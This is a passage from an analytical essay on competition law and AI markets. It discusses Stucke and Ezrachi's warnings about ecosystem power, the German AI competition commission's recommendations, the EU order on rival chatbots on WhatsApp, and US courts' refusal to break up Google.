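Stucke and Ezrachi predict that these dependencies could produce an AI app store with plenty of apps, but none that threatened the owner's model or its other businesses. As models improve, they can do more jobs without special adaptation, so the owner may start to sell products it previously left to its customers. For example, a company that supplies the model behind a language app such as Duolingo could launch its own.

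Suppose Google ran such a store and the apps in it used Google's model. It would have four ways to punish a competitor:

- remove the app from the store, or make it hard to find;
- cut the app off from the model, or from its most advanced version;
- refuse the developer the computing power or data it would need to build its own model;
- make the app work badly, for instance by responding slowly to its users' requests.

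The developer could take its app to Apple or Microsoft, but Stucke and Ezrachi think they might treat it the same way, because they may also want to sell a language app. The threat would work only if every owner of a good enough model refused the developer. An owner with no language app of its own would gain a paying customer by accepting.

This goes beyond the super-platform thesis. In Stucke and Ezrachi's earlier example, Apple could make it harder for riders to reach Uber, but Uber's own software still matched them with drivers. The owner of an AI app store would supply the technology that makes the product work, as well as the route to its users. They infer that the owner could influence which products developers attempt. Developers might use AI to transform banking or education, but would avoid anything that threatened the owner's search engine or office software. OpenAI is a partial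 counterexample, since it built ChatGPT while relying on Microsoft's cloud and now competes with Microsoft for business customers.

A version of the store already exists. In October 2025 OpenAI launched Apps in ChatGPT, which lets people use services such as Spotify, Expedia and Canva without leaving the conversation. Küsters and Kullas see it as confirming their March 2024 warning about app stores for AI. But the launch partners were established businesses with their own websites and customers. If OpenAI removed Spotify, Spotify would lose a way to reach listeners, but its service would keep working. A start-up whose whole product runs on OpenAI's model would be in a much weaker position.

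### Competition among models

Stucke and Ezrachi do not think the trap is bound to close. They name five developments that could prevent it:

1. Training may need less data, and computing power may become cheaper.
2. More developers may offer good models, especially if customers can switch between them. Mistral, a French company, said it had trained a model for about $22 million that performed similarly to ones costing OpenAI $50 million to $100 million.
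3. Accessible or partly open models may let other firms challenge the owners of the leading ones.
4. Models may become interchangeable commodities, so that adapting and running them matters more than training them.
5. AI may make it cheaper to start a business, for example by writing its software.

Much of the evidence since then supports the second point. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from 2026, counts the developers with a model on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, meaning that no other model offers the same quality for less money. The number of these developers rose from two to eight in about three years, and models typically stayed on the frontier for only a few months. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 to 47. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent.

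The falling prices offer only limited reassurance, because the flytrap strategy also begins with low prices and generous terms. The turnover at the frontier is better evidence against it, since an app developer who faces a price increase is likely to find a good alternative. However, the number of model developers does not show how many customers each has, and the OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic. Lower prices per unit of text also do not guarantee a smaller bill, because AI agents process far more text per task than chatbots do.

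In March 2024 Küsters and Kullas expected one company to take most of the market for models. By January 2026 their concern had "significantly reduced", partly because Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among programmers. They cite a mid-2025 estimate by Menlo Ventures that gave Anthropic's Claude 42 percent of the market for AI coding and OpenAI 21 percent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures. Küsters and Kullas also think the improvement may not last, because the next generation of models will need enormous amounts of money and electricity.

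Chinese developers have strengthened the case for the first and third factors. DeepSeek's low training costs support the first, although those costs exclude most of its spending. Longpre and colleagues, whom Küsters and Kullas cite, examined 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads. In 2025 China's share passed the United States' for the first time, mainly because of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. Downloads are a poor measure of commercial use, as the preference for closed models on OpenRouter suggests, but they show that developers have alternatives.

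The evidence on the last two factors is mixed. In *AI agents* (2026), the French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence) observes that models are becoming more alike in performance, which supports the commodity argument. It also finds that companies can enter the market for agents more easily than the market for training models, since they can build on someone else's model. Growing is harder, because running an agent costs far more over time than training it, and the cost rises with every additional user. Stucke and Ezrachi had suggested that a shift from training to running models might favour smaller firms, because cheaper chips could run them, but the French findings suggest that it may favour firms with plenty of money.

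### AI agents as gateways

Even developers with a wide choice of models may increasingly have to reach customers through AI agents, whose users may never visit the websites themselves. The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* presents this as a danger to democracy as well as to markets, because a few companies could also gain political power.

The French authority found in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held more than 84 percent of the market for agents. It sees large advantages for companies that can put an agent into a phone, browser, search engine or office program that people already use. Google has built its Gemini models into its products, and Microsoft has built Copilot into its office software. The European court found that people stay with pre-installed apps, which suggests that such placement could matter for agents as it did for search. Owners of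 popular services can also shut out rival agents, as Meta tried to do on WhatsApp.

Distribution has not decided which companies lead so far. OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the leading three without a phone system or an established search engine, while Microsoft did not join them despite having Windows and Office. Google, the third, is the only one of the five Tech Barons among the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic may find it harder to keep their place if Google's agent becomes the one most people find on a new phone.

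Online shops have reason to worry whichever company wins. Agents currently send them less than 5 percent of their traffic, but the French authority reports that the share could reach 20 to 25 percent by 2030. When an agent completes a purchase, the shop also loses the record of what the customer looked at, which it would otherwise use to improve its service. A hotel-booking site can choose among dozens of models for its own chatbot, but it has far less choice about the agents that determine whether travellers see its offers.

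## What Ezrachi wants competition enforcers to do

Stucke and Ezrachi want authorities to act before the AI supply chain's direction is settled. They think antitrust enforcement failed against the Tech Barons because it came too late and did too little. Cases took years, and many ended in fines that left the company's market position intact. US courts also judge much of this conduct under the "rule of reason", weighing harms against benefits case by case, which makes lawsuits slow and expensive.

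### An agenda with few details

Their main proposal is that authorities and courts should assess ecosystem power as well as power in a single market. They want action against companies that use ecosystem power to entrench themselves. Such a company might use its strength in one market to win another, or tie products together, for instance by selling cloud computing only to customers who also take its AI model. It might also exclude rivals by denying them something they need.

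Stucke and Ezrachi want authorities to step in "even when the market is not yet concentrated". This would be a large change in the United States, where the law on monopolisation generally reaches only companies that have a monopoly or are dangerously close to one. The proposal would change less in Europe, because although EU law also requires a dominant position, the abuse can harm competition in a neighbouring market where the company is still small. They give no test for ecosystem power, such as a number of users or linked markets.

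Their other proposals are even vaguer. They say structural separation "may need to be explored more often", but not which layers of the supply chain to separate. They think the DMA offers incomplete relief and may need changes, but don't name any. They want enforcement capacity to grow to match the level of business activity, and countries to cooperate because none can enforce competition alone. Governments should also support new AI companies with grants, tax breaks, loans, guarantees and capital. Lawmakers would have to weigh all this against the burden on companies and the effect on foreign investment.

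### Competition that makes models less safe

Funding new developers and acting against exclusion would both produce more rivals, but Stucke and Ezrachi end their list by warning that rivalry can do harm. Companies were already racing to release models that were biased or made things up, and anyone who called for caution was told that less regulated countries would take the lead. Stucke and Ezrachi call this "toxic competition" and want authorities to consider what kind of rivalry they are encouraging.

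Suppose two developers each need three months to test a new model for dangerous uses. If only one skips the tests, it has the market to itself for three months, so both have a reason to skip them. A third competitor would add to the pressure. The developers could agree to wait, but that might break competition law's ban on cartels. They could also merge, which would end the race between them but leave customers with fewer suppliers.

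A law requiring every developer to run safety tests would remove the reward for skipping them, however many competitors there were. More competition is therefore compatible with safer models if safety rules come from outside competition law. Stucke and Ezrachi want several kinds of law to work together, but they don't explain what a competition authority should do where safety rules are missing. For example, an authority might have to decide whether to approve a merger because the merged company promised more thorough testing.

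### The German commission

The 2025 German coalition agreement promised an expert commission on competition and AI. The Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz published its conclusions in *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* on 28 April 2026. The economics ministry had asked for concrete ways to make German and European AI companies competitive and Europe technologically sovereign, with particular attention to competition law. The mandate thus covered both open markets and the success of European business, two goals that can conflict.

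The ministry appointed 15 members, including Ezrachi. The co-chairs were Rupprecht Podszun, a law professor in Düsseldorf, Rolf Schumann of the technology company Schwarz Digits, and the computer scientist and entrepreneur Sebastian Thrun. Most of the others came from businesses, including Deutsche Telekom, SAP and Siemens. The members together adopted seven principles and 20 recommendations, though these did not necessarily reflect each member's opinion. Only Podszun and three colleagues are responsible for the long commentary that explains the principles and recommendations.

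The German commission was much more specific about the DMA than Stucke and Ezrachi. It wanted AI applications to count as "core platform services", the category to which the law's duties apply. Lawmakers wrote the DMA before generative AI was in mass use, but Podszun's team argues that the law's category of virtual assistants already covers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A service normally qualifies if it has 45 million end users and 10,000 business users in the EU. It is unclear who a chatbot's business users are, so the team suggests counting the businesses that the chatbot selects for its answers.

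The German commission also wanted the DMA to cover the leading cloud providers. In November 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DMA, began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Podszun's team puts their EU market shares at about 30 and 25 percent. Designation would stop a cloud provider from using its business customers' data to compete with them, one of the risks AI developers face.

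Such duties achieve little if enforcement is slow. The European Commission aims to finish DMA non-compliance cases within 12 months. By April 2026 it had missed that target in every completed case, though three took only about 13 months. Two cases against Alphabet, Google's parent company, had been open for more than 25 months. Podszun's team suggests that Germany lend staff to the Commission, as the Netherlands does. The team also worries about an April 2026 proposal to give US institutions a say in European digital policy. Stucke and Ezrachi regard international cooperation as essential, but the proposal suggests that it could also weaken enforcement.

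The recommendations on mergers cover partnerships, passive investments and "acqui-hires", in which a company hires most of a start-up's staff instead of buying it. Whether EU merger rules apply depends largely on turnover, which a young AI company may not have. Germany also reviews deals worth more than €400 million, but only if the target already does significant business in the country, so the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI or its hiring of Inflection's staff. Podszun's team would extend the rule to companies that are likely to become active in Germany.

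Much of the rest is industrial policy. The German commission recommended building data centres and cloud services in step with demand, and using public bodies as "anchor customers" for European suppliers. It also proposed a state investment fund of about €300 billion for 2026 to 2035. Some of the commission's members could benefit from these measures, since Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits sell cloud services. Podszun acknowledges that interests overlapped but saw nothing improper or hidden.

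| Issue | Stucke and Ezrachi | German commission |
|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | Consider it more often | No recommendation |
| DMA | Changes may be necessary | Cover AI applications and leading clouds; adapt the duties |
| Mergers and partnerships | Not among the closing proposals | Stricter review and new theories of harm |
| Support for European AI | Grants, tax breaks, loans, guarantees, capital | Public contracts and a fund of about €300 billion |
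| EU AI Act | Could help with safety risks | Simplify it and allow more time to comply |

Ezrachi's signed statement in the report is close to the article but puts mergers first. He calls for "more flexible jurisdictional thresholds" and for criteria that account for AI collaborations and ecosystem power. He also wants stronger action against leveraging and exclusion, public investment, and help for emerging companies. He does not mention structural separation.

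The largest difference concerns safety. The German commission distinguished rules that open markets, such as the DMA, from rules that serve other purposes and sometimes create disproportionate work. It put the AI Act in the second group and did not discuss AI's wider effects on society. That makes sense for a body concerned with business, but it weakens the kind of outside safety rule that Stucke and Ezrachi's case for more competition depends on.

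### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta's treatment of rival chatbots on WhatsApp tests how quickly existing law can work. Meta changed its terms for business customers to stop other companies from offering general AI assistants through the app, but kept its own, Meta AI. Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the new terms while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own case that month.

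Meta then offered to admit competitors for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the European Commission's head of competition policy, said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. According to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026), Meta had five working days to comply, and the order was the first of its kind since 2019. If Meta disobeys, it faces fines of up to 10 percent of its annual revenue. Meta said it would appeal. The main investigation has no deadline.

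An interim order of this kind requires initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable damage to competition. For a final decision, the European Commission must prove that Meta dominates a defined market, such as messaging apps, and that its conduct could restrict competition by means other than offering a better product. Meta can respond with an objective justification, for example that chatbots overload its systems.

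Meta argued along these lines, claiming that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out. The European Commission rejected both claims, and MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises the full decision. Whether rivals need WhatsApp matters less than it once did. The Court of Justice long required companies demanding access to a dominant firm's facilities to show that they could not do without them. In February 2025, in a case about Google's in-car system Android Auto, it dropped that condition for platforms that the owner had developed for other companies to use as well. Meta had allowed rival chatbots on WhatsApp before it changed its terms.

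Stucke and Ezrachi wrote their article before this dispute, so the following application of their idea is not their own. An authority assessing ecosystem power would look beyond messaging to Facebook, Instagram, Meta's advertising business and Meta AI, and ask what Meta gains across all of them by excluding competitors. For example, if people began to search and shop through an independent assistant inside WhatsApp, Meta might lose advertising revenue on its other services. The authority could also consider whether Meta might exclude competitors from Instagram, and write an order covering both apps.

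The result in this case would probably be the same, because ordinary competition law already covers the conduct. The test would matter more if WhatsApp were one of several popular messaging apps rather than the dominant one. An authority could still act on the basis of Meta's other services, but Meta would find it harder to know in advance what the law allowed.

German law already has a version of this idea that reduces the uncertainty. Under section 19a of the country's competition act, the Bundeskartellamt first decides whether a company has paramount significance across markets. It can then prohibit listed practices, such as favouring the company's own products, throughout the company's business. The authority has designated all five Tech Barons. Podszun's team notes that the authority has not yet used the power specifically to open up AI markets. It also has not designated OpenAI, which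 controls one of the most important new gateways.

Meta objected that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use for free a service that many European businesses pay for. The complaint is reasonable, but Meta had first banned the large companies' chatbots altogether and then set a fee that, in the European Commission's view, kept them out. The order also protects smaller developers, which are the most likely to leave the market during a long investigation.

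### Why US courts have refused break-ups

American judges have found that Google broke the law in two markets but have not split up the company. The search case, which the government won in 2024, concerned payments like the estimated $20 billion Apple received in 2022 for making Google its default search engine. In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop the payments, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors.

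Mehta allowed the payments partly because AI competition seemed to threaten Google's position in search, a decision Vaheesan (2026) criticises in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*. (Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government.) Mehta also feared harm to the companies that receive the money, though Vaheesan thinks Apple, Samsung and Verizon would manage without it. But Mehta extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini app, so that Google could not use such contracts to win the chatbot market.

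This reasoning bears directly on Ezrachi's question, because Mehta treated AI as a possible disruptor of Google and so as a reason for restraint. If Google absorbs AI instead, that restraint will have helped Google, though the ban on exclusive contracts for Gemini gives some protection against this.

The advertising case involved a clear example of tying. Google ran AdX, an exchange where websites sell advertising space, and gave publishers full access only if they used its own tool, DFP. Judge Leonie Brinkema found this "coercive" in April 2025. But in September 2026 she refused to make Google sell either business and ordered it to open up its advertising technology instead. The Justice Department welcomed that order but left open an appeal over her refusal to break up the business, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

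Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US authorities have tried three times to break up large technology companies and failed each time. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come, and the Google search case is on appeal. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government asked an appeals court to overturn the decision that allows the payments. Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

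These rulings make structural separation the least realistic of Stucke and Ezrachi's proposals, at least in American courts. The judges refused to order it even after long trials established that Google had broken the law. A court could not order a cloud provider to give up its AI models merely because the combination might cause trouble later. Early separation would require either new legislation or a merger authority's decision to block the combination.

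### Acting early or waiting for proof

Barnett objects to early action on principle. The title of his paper refers to *Minority Report*, a story in which the police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. He fears that enforcers will punish companies for harms that might never occur and so discourage investments that bring new developers into the market. Stucke and Ezrachi acknowledge the general argument that intervention in a fast-moving market can easily miss its target.

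The German report contains a small example of that danger. Podszun's team wrote that OpenAI still had to provide its API products exclusively through Microsoft's cloud, and cited this as evidence of close ties between clouds and models. Microsoft's new terms with OpenAI had ended that restriction the day before the report appeared. If an authority had spent a year preparing a case against the restriction, the new terms would have made the case moot.

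Stucke and Ezrachi argue that keeping a market contestable is far easier than restoring competition later. They report that many competition officials have admitted to them that their agencies missed or underestimated the forces that produced the Tech Barons. Enforcement can also be slow. In the European case over Google's shopping service, companies complained in 2009, the European Commission reached its decision in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld it only in 2024. Podszun's team also argues that waiting was the mistake authorities made with digital platforms.

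That history shows that late action often fails, but not that early action would have chosen the right targets. In 2005, for example, an authority might have worried about Nokia's power over mobile phones. The team's claim that a few companies already control AI models is also questionable. The team cites an *Economist* cover story about five men on whom AI development is said to depend, but three of them, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, lead companies outside the five Tech Barons. Authorities have some reason to be patient about AI models because the number of competitive models is growing. They have less reason to wait where a company already controls access to users, as Meta does on WhatsApp.

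How much proof an authority should need also depends on the consequences of a mistake. If the European Commission has misjudged WhatsApp, Meta will have carried its competitors' messages for free for up to three years, and can then resume charging. A mistaken order to separate a cloud business from its AI models could permanently destroy savings that lower prices for customers. Stucke and Ezrachi's case for speed is therefore stronger for temporary access orders than for structural separation.
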